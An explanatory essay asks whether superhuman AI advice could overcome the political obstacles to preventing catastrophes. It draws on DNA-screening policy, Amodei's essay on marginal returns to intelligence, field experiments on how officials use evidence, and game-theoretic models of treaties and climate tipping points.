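# Superhuman AI advice and the political obstacles to preventing catastrophe

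## What is the argument that AI advice leaves prevention stuck?

Governments have known for years about measures that would lower the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and severe climate change, but have not adopted many of them. Some technologists expect a sufficiently capable AI system to find a solution. Sceptics reply that governments do not lack solutions. Here, *prevention* means any measure that lowers the chance or scale of those catastrophes, and *superhuman AI advice* means analysis and recommendations better than any human expert's, given to people who keep the power to decide. A *political bottleneck* is an obstacle to a known measure that comes from interests, decision rules or execution rather than missing knowledge.

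Screening DNA orders is a clear example. Commercial laboratories make DNA to order, and someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus could buy parts of it this way. A company that screens compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who is buying, and fills, delays or refuses the order. Many major suppliers already screen voluntarily, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the United States to make screening compulsory.

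The United States has made DNA screening mandatory only in part. On 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline set by executive order, the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science money to buy only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The policy takes full force in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, as Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan point out in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills, and major synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole US market, but neither bill had passed by mid-November. Melissa Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026)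 calls this agreement between the parties and the industry rare, but still counts congressional gridlock among the main challenges.

An AI far better than any analyst in this field could improve the screening software and quite possibly draft a better bill. It is harder to see what the AI could add to what Congress has already heard about whether to screen.

### The argument in steps

Put generally, the argument runs like this:

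1. Prevention needs knowledge of what to do, agreement among everyone whose consent the measure requires, and execution.
2. Advice, however good, supplies knowledge.
3. For many of the measures that matter, most of the knowledge is already there.
4. Agreement and execution therefore set the pace, and better advice changes it little.

Suppose a preventive measure takes 2 years to devise, 12 to agree on and 6 to carry out, or 20 in all. An AI that devises it instantly cuts the total to 18 years, a saving of 10%. A more capable AI would save no more time, because devising the measure already takes none. Computer engineers call this principle, that speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part takes, Amdahl's law.

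The figures also show that step 2 is the weak point of the argument. In them, intelligence shortens only the first 2 years, but negotiators spend a good deal of the next 12 on analysis too, working out what the other side would accept and what it is bluffing about. If good advice also cut the 12 years to 6 and the 6 years of execution to 4, the total would fall to 10 years, a saving of half. The figures could also overstate the saving. If one indispensable party will never consent, the measure never happens, and instant analysis saves no time.

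### Marginal returns to intelligence

The best-known vocabulary for this problem comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a signatory of the letter on DNA screening. Amodei borrowed the term "marginal return" from economics, where it means the extra output from one more unit of labour or land while everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposed applying the idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Economists have taken up the question, and Benjamin Jones opens a chapter on AI with Amodei's passage.

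Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow, and hardware and people respond, at their own pace.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, even an enormous gain in computing power extends the forecast only slightly.
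- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **Physical laws.**

Most of the agreement and execution problems in the argument fall into Amodei's category of constraints from humans. His examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, which work technically but have had much less effect than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fear.

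He expects these constraints to bind tightly in the short run and loosen later as intelligence "routes around" them, though they never disappear entirely. If clinical trials are slow, AI might improve the trial system, help create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy, or advance the science until trials become cheaper or less necessary. On climate, he expects AI-driven research to make cutting emissions so much cheaper that many of the objections no longer apply.

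Amodei is less confident about politics, though. He sees no strong reason to think AI will structurally favour peace, since conflict is adversarial and AI can help either side. He also says that people mostly adopt new technologies when they can choose individually, and that the technologies that stall tend to depend on collective political decisions. Nearly every measure against nuclear war, pandemics or climate change depends on such a decision. Amodei's company profits when people believe in what AI can do, which is a reason to discount the hopeful passages and perhaps to give these concessions more weight than their place in the essay suggests.

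The economist Tyler Cowen replied within the month in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). He expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints limit it more. They disagree about how much these constraints slow progress, and neither offers a measurement that would settle it.

A formal version does exist for the economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, split production into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I. They combine the two with a standard function that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. In its simplest form:

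Y = [a·P^ρ + (1 − a)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, a is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ governs how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, meaning that production needs both. If P is fixed and I grows without limit, the intelligence term shrinks to zero and output levels off at a^(1/ρ)·P. With invented values of a = ½, ρ = −1 and P = 1, output is 1 when I is 1, about 1.82 when I is 10 and 1.98 when I is 100, but it never reaches 2. When ρ is positive, output grows without limit as I does.

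Kording and Marinescu support the negative value by pointing to the computer revolution, when computing costs collapsed but growth rose only moderately. However, their baseline figure is an existing estimate for labour and capital in manufacturing, and the saturation follows from it. They also model wages and output rather than political decisions. Still, the equation helps show what Amodei and the sceptics disagree about. If P stands for consent and intelligence cannot substitute for it, the returns to intelligence in prevention level off quickly. They need not level off if intelligence can substitute for consent, for instance by inventing a technology that people adopt without anyone's permission. Kording and Marinescu allow for something similar in the economy, where technical progress may turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise substitutability over time.

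### What counts as a known solution

Step 3 is that the knowledge already exists. Alex Friedman (2026) illustrates this with a fable in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*. In 2035, after $15 trillion of investment, people ask a superintelligence how to decarbonise. It tells them that they have had the roadmap since the early 2020s and that the roadmap requires more than $6 trillion of investment a year. Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, concludes that climate change is a problem of willpower and that technology companies mistake it for a problem of information.

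This argument is effective rhetoric, but it assumes that a better mind would have nothing to add to the roadmap, and Amodei expects AI to change the roadmap's cost. Friedman says that even nuclear fusion would not rescue the climate once warming has passed its tipping points, but that point is about delay. His remedies include a carbon tax and a rebuilt electricity grid, and he admits that American politics will make both difficult.

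A *known solution* here means a measure that most people who study the risk expect to lower it, and that governments could carry out with existing means if they chose to. It may still be expensive or incomplete. DNA screening qualifies even though Severance and Jordan want the government to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences, which suggests the technical work is unfinished. Cutting carbon emissions qualifies as a goal, though economists and governments still disagree about the best policy for achieving it.

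The label "political bottleneck" is hard to apply to nuclear disarmament. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 75 states parties and 26 other signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). None of them is a nuclear-armed state. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the conference that nuclear weapons do not make the world safer, but nuclear-armed governments and many of their allies believe that deterrence has prevented a major war. If they are right, they have a good reason to reject disarmament, and calling their refusal a political bottleneck assumes that they are wrong.

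The disagreement is partly about facts, but superhuman analysis can't settle even that part, because the relevant evidence is a handful of crises and no war between major nuclear powers. Amodei's particle physicists are in the same position, with too little data for any amount of cleverness to choose between theories. Limits on arsenals are less contested as a way of lowering risk, but New START, the last treaty capping US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

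### What "willpower" lumps together

Even when a solution is known, "willpower" is a poor diagnosis because it covers several obstacles that good advice would affect very differently. Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life who says he has not studied the serious literature on AI, comes closer in a blog post. He observes that the world has about ten times as many human brains as in 1800, and that this has not improved the human condition enormously because people struggle to coordinate and have conflicting interests. That is too gloomy, since life expectancy has more than doubled since then, but the added brainpower did not make the conflicts go away. Levine grants that a single machine with the power of a million minds would be far better coordinated than a million people, but he adds that corporations and states will build such machines for conflicting ends.

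Political scientists and economists have more exact names for these obstacles, and DNA screening can illustrate most of them. Suppose every country would be safer if all of them screened, but each does better by leaving the cost to the others. This is a *collective action problem*, and a country that benefits from the others' screening without contributing is *free riding*. The worry is practical because about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, and a buyer whom American firms turn away can try somewhere with laxer rules. Every government could understand the situation perfectly and still choose not to screen.

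Decision rules can also block prevention. A *veto player* is a person, party, chamber or state whose consent a change requires. The *winset* is the set of alternatives that every required actor prefers to the status quo. If the winset is empty, no proposal will pass, however ingenious. If it contains a proposal that nobody has found yet, a clever adviser could help a great deal by finding it. A large majority is not enough when the rules require the consent of particular actors. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has 179 parties, but The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs.

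A measure that benefits a country overall can still be defeated in domestic politics. *Concentrated losers*, a small group who each lose much from a policy, have strong reason to organise against it, while *diffuse beneficiaries*, a large group who each gain a little, mostly do not bother to organise for it. A *side payment*, money or another benefit given in return for consent, may buy off the losers. An *integrative deal* goes further by trading across several issues, so that each side gains on what it values most.

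Bargains also fail for lack of trust. One side may have *private information* about its costs or intentions that it has reason to misstate, such as a supplier's true cost of compliance. Or it may face a *commitment problem*, meaning it cannot make a promise binding when it would later gain by breaking it. Once a deal is signed, whether it is carried out depends on *state capacity*, a government's ability to do what it has decided. Intelligence can help find an overlooked deal, but making a rival's promise credible ten years from now is mostly not a matter of intelligence, or at least not in a way that an adviser to one side can arrange.

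### Advice, authority and two versions of the thesis

This argument concerns only advice. Amodei's "powerful AI" also takes actions online, orders materials, directs experiments and works alone on tasks for weeks. He says such systems would speed up progress on social problems, especially if they are not confined to analysis. His forecast therefore does not directly rebut the claim that advice alone changes little.

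Authority means the power to make the decision, and he does not think governments will, or should, hand that power over economic policy to an AI. Elsewhere in the essay he imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" raising growth in poor countries, then asks how to get governments to adopt them while respecting self-determination. Agreement is again the obstacle, because governments would have to agree to use the AI. The same problem arises for an *AI delegate*, a system with authority to negotiate or act for a person, firm or state. In practice the line between advice and authority can blur, since a minister who signs whatever the system recommends makes the decision only formally. She can still refuse, however, and a legislature can still vote her down.

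If advice is kept separate from authority, the thesis has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version, that advice can never remove the political obstacles, relies mistakenly on the definition of a political bottleneck. By definition, such a bottleneck is not a lack of knowledge about the measure, but other kinds of knowledge might still remove it, such as which clause a senator objects to or what it would take to compensate a losing industry. A single case in which a better-designed bargain got a stalled measure moving would refute the stronger version.

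The moderate thesis is that advice weakens some obstacles, leaves others in place and adds new ones, for instance by giving opponents equally good advisers. It is much more plausible than the strong thesis, but almost any outcome fits it unless its defenders identify the obstacle and predict how advice would affect it. With DNA screening, for example, if the trouble in Congress is mainly two unmerged bills and a crowded calendar, an AI could make a difference within months by drafting a joint text and working out which changes each sponsor would accept. If the trouble is that suppliers profit from not screening, or that people fear foreign competitors will take the business, the same AI would produce an excellent joint text, but the bill would probably still not advance.

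## Does better analysis change what governments decide?

The argument that better advice would not overcome the obstacles to prevention assumes that officials would decide much the same if they knew more. Economists have tested versions of this assumption by giving research findings to some officials and not others, and by tracking what governments did with the results of their own trials. The decisions were small, such as whether to send a letter, and the advice came from human researchers. The studies are still useful because they show how much good information changes decisions when officials face almost no obstacles to acting on it.

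### Telling Brazilian mayors what works

The most encouraging result comes from a study in Brazil, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). The researchers worked with the national confederation of municipalities at its convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They invited 881 of the study's 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor presented trials of such letters, with a main estimate of a 12% gain, and handed out a short written summary.

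Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. About 32% of the uninvited ones were using tax reminders. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended the session, so the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not. The invitation raised the use of reminders by about 4 percentage points, which they scaled up to estimate that attending raised it by 10.3 points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could be close to zero or as high as 20 points.

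Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that governments already know what experts know. Researchers had been testing reminder letters since the 1990s, and a third of the towns already used reminders of some kind. But many of the people who could adopt the letters either didn't know about them or weren't convinced, and telling these people about the research changed what some of them did.

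It is less clear that the quality of the evidence mattered. Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that recommending the letters without any trial results would have worked as well. If so, an AI that supplied far better evidence would have achieved little more than a trusted colleague who recommended the letters.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues found that officials do want evidence. They gave 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and let them spend tickets to see the results of a study on early-childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up tickets that the researchers valued at about $36. After seeing a result, they shifted their own estimates about a third of the way towards the study's on average, although about a quarter did not change theirs at all.

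### What US cities did with their own evidence

American cities had even better information because they had produced it themselves. Between 2015 and 2019 the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public services, helped 30 US cities run 73 randomised trials of letters, postcards and emails. One trial tested a simpler notice for people with unpaid traffic fines. City staff helped design each message, and legal and political objections were settled before its trial began.

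For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos spent a year asking every department involved whether it had used the tested message after the test. Departments had used it in 20 of the 73 cases (27%).

Stronger evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 25% of the messages that had shown no benefit, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a significant one. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but that difference could be due to chance.

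The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 trials that only reworded an existing mailing, but kept the mailing in only 6 of the 52 trials that introduced a new one. That is a gap of 55 percentage points, while the researchers and practitioners whom the economists had asked to forecast the results expected a gap of 11. Two of the new mailings improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points, and the cities dropped both.

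DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A department that already sends a yearly letter has staff and a routine for sending it, so changing the words is easy. Nobody has the job of sending a letter that existed only for a trial. Printing costs don't explain the gap, since it was about the same for emails. When the researchers asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful message, the officials ranked priority from senior decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and reminders last.

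These figures allow a rough estimate of what a superhuman analyst could have added. If an AI had designed all 73 messages so well that each produced a significant improvement, adoption would have risen from 27% to about 30%, assuming cities adopted them at the same rate as the messages that did produce significant improvements. If the AI had instead made every new mailing as easy to continue as an old one, adoption might have approached 67%. The 67% figure is generous because the cities did not choose at random which trials used existing mailings, though the gap between new and existing mailings held up in comparisons of trials within the same city.

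Evidence did seem to matter once a routine was in place. Among the 21 trials of existing mailings, cities adopted 45% of the messages without a significant effect and 90% of those with one. That comparison rests on few cases, but it makes sense because the cities were going to send a letter anyway. They only had to choose which letter to send, and a trial can show which one works best.

### How much do officials misread evidence?

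Misreading evidence might also keep officials from acting on it as well as they could, and an AI adviser could plausibly fix that. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people, mainly through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Respondents estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment and said how sure they were. They then saw invented study results, randomly better or worse than their estimate, and estimated again.

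Respondents changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were, though the evidence for this second bias was weaker. In Vivalt and Coville's simulation, a typical respondent who saw six new studies would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for someone who weighed the same evidence correctly. The respondent would also be too confident, with a range of plausible effects 31% narrower than it should be. Hjort and colleagues looked for a similar good-news bias among the Brazilian officials and did not find one.

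Better presentation can reduce these errors. In a small additional test, Vivalt and Coville found that people took precision into account better when they saw the number of participants in a study instead of a confidence interval. An AI could present results this way in every briefing a minister reads. However, the correction is worth less than half a percentage point of enrolment, and few decisions about programmes are close enough for that to change the outcome.

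Respondents also divided a small amount of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw larger effects for cash transfers gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the money, and those who saw less certain results gave them 8.4 points less. The evidence clearly affected how they divided the money, but nobody had to take it from another programme or defend the choice to voters.

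### When a better estimate changes the decision

A simplified version of the model that DellaVigna and colleagues use helps show when better analysis matters. Before seeing a study, an official thinks a measure has benefit μ, with variance σ² expressing her uncertainty. The study reports a benefit s, with variance v. If she combines the two correctly, her new estimate is:

m = (v·μ + σ²·s) / (σ² + v)

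She adopts the measure if m is greater than c, which is everything the measure costs her, including money, staff time and political trouble.

In an invented example, she starts with μ = 2 and σ² = 1, and a study reports s = 6 with v = 3, which raises her estimate to 3. If an AI then produces a perfect study, with v = 0, that confirms the benefit of 6, her estimate becomes 6. If c is 1, she would have adopted the measure before seeing any study. If c is 4, she adopts it only after the perfect study. If c is 10, she refuses either way. Better analysis changes her decision only when c is between 3 and 6.

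The reminder letters cost little, few people objected to them, and a Brazilian mayor has the authority to send them. In the experiments, evidence changed decisions when the measure was cheap, uncontested and within one office's power. Even then, it often failed to do so if nobody had the job of carrying the measure out.

Most major prevention measures have a much higher c. A national leader also usually counts only the benefit that reaches her own country and voters, which may be a small share of the total. Proving that a measure would save a million lives worldwide does not change how many of those people live in her constituency.

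### From city halls to treaties

Evidence may matter less to national governments than it did in these experiments, for two reasons. Both studies of city governments dealt with measures that the researchers describe as easy to adopt, and in both the researchers warn that evidence may have less effect on costlier or more politically sensitive measures. The participants were also unusually open to evidence. The US cities had volunteered to run trials, the mayors who attended the session had chosen to come, and many of the people Vivalt and Coville surveyed were at workshops about evaluating programmes.

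On the other hand, Hjort and colleagues compare the mayors to heads of state because both are elected leaders with real power over policy. In the US cities, the main problem seems to have been that the measure was too minor for senior officials to care about. A pandemic treaty or an arms control agreement gets a minister's attention, at least for a while, so inertia may matter less. The city results might therefore exaggerate how often governments ignore good evidence, and we can learn little from them about how often governments overrule it.

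The closest national parallel to the reminder letters is a measure that a government can adopt on its own and that hardly anyone opposes, such as stockpiling protective equipment. Better analysis could well help there, particularly if it came with draft purchase orders. At the other extreme, a treaty requires several governments to agree, and each has to get it past its own legislature and industries. None of the three experiments included a decision of that kind, so applying their results to treaties is a matter of judgement.

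### What changes when the adviser is an AI

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, an AI adviser could answer a mayor's questions about her own town at any hour and prepare the mailing list and the letter as well as the evidence. The US results suggest that this administrative help might be more useful than the analysis.

Whether officials would trust an AI's advice is harder to predict. The Brazilian mayors heard the findings at a conference run by an organisation they knew, in a session that named Columbia and Harvard, and Hjort and colleagues warn that officials might receive the same findings differently from another source. Officials might dismiss an AI's advice because they cannot question its motives or hold it responsible, or accept it too readily because it is fluent and saves them work. Their response probably depends on whether the advice agrees with what they already wanted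 to do.

Usage figures would not show whether AI advice improves decisions, because an official can ask an AI for a memo, file it and then do what she was going to do anyway. Researchers could run a better test, modeled on the Brazilian experiment, by randomly giving some offices access to an AI adviser and checking a year or two later which policies were in force. They would also need to compare the AI with an equally timely human adviser, to tell whether superhuman analysis made the difference or whether the office only needed a reminder about the problem.

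### Can a new idea loosen a political constraint?

Good advice might not only improve estimates of m but also lower c, by finding a version of the measure that its opponents can accept. The economist Dani Rodrik makes the best case for this in *When Ideas Trump Interests* (2014). Economists often blame bad policy on powerful groups that benefit from it. Rodrik argues that what a group sees as its interest depends on its ideas about what it wants, how the world works and which strategies are available. A new policy idea can therefore change the outcome even if the balance of power stays the same.

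China's farm reforms show how a policy's design can overcome opposing interests. In the late 1970s, farmers had to deliver grain to the state at fixed prices. Letting the market set prices would have raised output, but it would also have cut the state's revenue and deprived urban workers of cheap food, so a conventional analysis of interests would have predicted deadlock. The government kept the compulsory deliveries and let farmers sell anything beyond them at market prices. This gave farmers a reason to grow more, while the state and urban workers kept what they already had.

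Ideas about how the world works can matter in the same way. In the 1950s and 1960s, many governments of poor countries planned their economies assuming that farmers and firms barely respond to prices. Research later showed that poor farmers respond to prices much as rich ones do, and governments began to change their policies. The analysis changed what they thought was in their interest, although it took a long time.

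Both examples have limits as a guide to prevention. China's reform had to satisfy powerful groups, but its leaders did not need to win a vote or get another country's signature. Looking back at successes also makes clever ideas seem more powerful than they are, because nobody keeps a list of the ones that went nowhere. Ideas and vested interests also "feed into each other", as Rodrik and Mukand (2018) put it in *The Political Economy of Ideas*, so an industry can pay for ideas that make its own position look like the public interest.

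The White House handled DNA screening in a similar way to China's reformers. It got around the gridlock in Congress by attaching the screening requirement to federal research money, which the government controls, but the requirement didn't cover private buyers.

To do better than this, superhuman advice would have to do more than strengthen the case for the measure. It would have to find a design nobody has proposed yet that is inside the winset, the set of policies with enough support to replace the status quo. That might mean compensating the losers or showing a government that it has overestimated the measure's cost. The people involved would also need to be able to check the reasoning, or trust whoever built the system. A treaty partner is unlikely to accept a rival's AI analysis as proof that a deal is in its interest.

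The search may also fail because the winset is empty. If an AI searched thoroughly and found nothing, and the negotiators believed it, they could stop redrafting the same proposal and work on changing what the parties want or who gets to decide.

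## Why do countries fail to cooperate when all would gain?

A treaty can fail even when its winset is not empty, because countries can free ride on it. The American economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of free riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The larger the group that shares a benefit, the smaller each contributor's share of it. Olson expected large groups to act together only if someone could force members to contribute, or if contributors got something that the others did not. Small groups have a better chance, especially if one member gains enough to make it worth providing the whole benefit alone.

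Governments overcome the problem at home by taxing people, but there is no world government to tax countries. A treaty therefore has to be what economists call self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) worked out how many countries such a treaty can include.

### A treaty among 100 countries

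In a version of Barrett's model with invented numbers, each of 100 identical countries either cuts its emissions by a fixed amount or does nothing. A cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 and is worth 1 to every country, including that one. If z countries cut, each of them gains z − 3.5, and each of the others gains z.

If all 100 countries cut, each gains 96.5. A country that cuts alone loses 2.5. Whatever the others do, a country is 2.5 better off not cutting. So if each follows its own interest, no country cuts and none gains.

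Now suppose some countries sign a treaty and decide together whether to cut. With k members, each gains k − 3.5 if they all cut, so cutting is worthwhile once there are four. Each of the four then gains 0.5, while each of the 96 outsiders gains 4.

The treaty is stable with four members. If one left, the remaining three would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they would stop, and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to zero. If an outsider joined, its gain would fall from 4 to 1.5. Any larger treaty is unstable, because a member gains by leaving while the others carry on. In a treaty of five, for example, leaving raises a member's gain from 1.5 to 4. So the only stable treaty that cuts any emissions has four members, and it delivers 386 of the 9,650 that the world could gain, or 4%. Even that treaty may be hard to reach, since every country would rather be one of the 96 outside it.

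Cheaper technology makes the treaty smaller. At a cost of 2.5, three members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so a fourth can leave without the others giving up their cuts. The three remaining members still gain 0.5 each, while outsiders gain 3. At a cost of 1.5, the treaty shrinks to two members. Once the cost falls below 1, a country gains by cutting alone, and all 100 do so without a treaty.

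Large treaties are possible when cutting is expensive. If cutting costs each country 95.5, the stable treaty has 96 members, but each country would gain only 4.5 even if all cut. Barrett proved more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain cooperation among all the world's countries only when the total gains from cooperating are small.

### Why threats and promises don't enlarge the treaty

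Countries deal with each other for decades, so those that cut could threaten to stop if anyone else did. Game theorists have shown that such threats can sustain cooperation among any number of sufficiently patient players. Barrett objects that in a large treaty nobody would believe the threat. Suppose all 100 countries are cutting and one stops. The other 99 would each still gain 95.5 by continuing to cut, but nothing if they carried out the threat, so they would agree to keep cutting.

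Barrett also considered a world in which every country keeps its promises. The treaty in the example is still no larger, because a country can decline to promise anything. Better verification, with or without AI, therefore can't solve this problem by itself.

Unlike those in the model, real countries differ in size, and a large one gets back more of the benefit of its own cuts. If ten of the 100 countries formed a union that made decisions as one, they would gain 6.5 each by cutting, whatever the other 90 did. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) reports that a common version of the model allows treaties of at most three members, but finds that treaties can be larger when countries also invest in clean technology and choose how long an agreement lasts. A small group of members would choose a short agreement, hoping others will join the next one. Short agreements discourage investment,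 because a country that has already built its wind farms can cut cheaply and will be asked to cut more next time. The lost investment makes everyone worse off, including the free riders, so staying out becomes less attractive.

Economists have little evidence for choosing between these models, because by Harstad's count there have been only two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris. Some economists also dispute whether free riding is the main cause of climate inaction.

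The logic of free riding fits some catastrophes better than others. New START had two parties, so free riding was never its main problem. Infectious disease fits better, because a country that vaccinates its people also protects its neighbours. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies the same theory to infectious disease.

### Perfect advice to each country

Suppose each of the 100 governments had a superhuman adviser that always told it the truth. If a government asked whether to cut emissions on its own, the adviser would answer that a cut would cost its country 3.5 and bring it a benefit of 1. If it asked whether to join the four countries already in the treaty, the adviser would answer that its gain would fall from 4 to 1.5. More data would only make these answers more certain. The adviser could add that every country would gain 96.5 if all of them cut, but the governments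 already know that.

Accurate advice might even reduce cooperation. A government that wrongly believed its own cut was worth 4 to it would make the cut until a good adviser corrected the mistake. Barrett argued similarly before the Kyoto negotiations that skilled negotiators, leadership and a community of active experts are not enough if the payoffs do not favour cooperation.

An AI adviser could be more useful if governments asked it which treaty other governments would want to join. The answer might depend on a fact about the climate that changes the payoffs, or on a rule the countries could adopt.

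### When knowing more does help

One such fact is the location of a tipping point, a level of emissions beyond which damage is sudden and very large. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied its effect with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played for real money in groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate change.

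Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, none of which was binding.

Half the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. The other half knew only that a computer would pick it after they had paid, with every value between 100 and 200 equally likely. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 reached it. All 20 groups that didn't know it suffered the loss, and 16 of them had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. On average, the groups that didn't know the threshold proposed a higher target than the others, about 166 chips, but bought fewer than 80.

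The incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each. A student who buys none saves €6 but loses €15 in the disaster and €0.75 in chip income, so it pays to contribute. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip also pays €0.05, so an expensive chip returns €0.20 for €1. Each student therefore gains by free-riding, even though the same chip is worth €2 to the group.

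Barrett and Dannenberg also varied what students knew about the size of the loss. Groups that knew only that it would be between €10 and €20 did just as well as groups that knew it exactly. This suggests that an AI adviser could affect cooperation much more by better estimating where a catastrophe starts than by better estimating how bad it would be.

How much better would it have to be? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that self-interested players can sustain the safe outcome only if

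Qmax − Qmin ≤ X / (cB − b)

Here Qmax and Qmin are the highest and lowest possible thresholds, X is the loss, cB is the price of an expensive chip and b is what each chip pays every player. In this game the right-hand side is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Groups should therefore be able to succeed when the range is 10 chips wide and fail when it is 20 wide. The results, from 500 students in all, came close to this prediction:

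| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version bought enough chips for at least a 30% chance of escape. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 did not make any group safe.

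Real negotiations last for decades, and any scientific breakthrough would arrive partway through. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tried to reproduce this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and stood to lose 90% of their remaining money if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss on average, compared with 42% when it could be anything from $0 to $240.

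Halfway through, some groups learned unexpectedly that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 did not help, and those groups had a 38% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the chance to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, that increase could be random. Players contributed significantly more after the more precise warning, but only two of those ten groups paid the full $132, or $22 per player, that would have guaranteed their safety.

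### Could AI locate the real thresholds?

One widely cited estimate is that the polar ice sheets could tip somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide. We can't work out from the experiments how far scientists would need to narrow that range, because the laboratory costs and losses are invented. Still, an AI that improved climate models, or spotted early signs of an approaching tipping point in satellite and ocean data, would provide the kind of knowledge that changed the students' behaviour.

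There are reasons to doubt that superhuman AI could reduce uncertainty about climate tipping points enough for countries to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that some tipping points may give no warning, and that warning signals can be false alarms, can miss real tipping points, and tend to come late. Hurlstone and colleagues add that the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop. Barrett told Climate Central that the uncertainty can never fall close to zero. He said this before today's AI systems existed, but his reason was how the climate behaves, and a more capable AI would still have too few observations of ice sheets collapsing.

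Governments would also have to trust the estimate, even if a rival's AI produced it. I expect AI to narrow the ranges somewhat, but the table above suggests that this may not be enough.

Expensive chips stand for costly measures such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. If they cost €0.60 instead of €1, the widest range that allows cooperation under the formula would grow from 15.8 chips to about 27, and the groups facing 140 to 160 could in theory succeed. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this. Cheaper technology shrinks the treaty in the 100-country example, but the formula implies that it could support cooperation where countries fear a tipping point.

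### Rules that change the payoffs

If the natural deterrent is too weak, countries can create a stronger one. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the features shared by fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without ruining them. There were clear limits on who could use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and users could help change them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and disputes were easy to settle. The state let users organise themselves, and larger systems were built up from smaller ones.

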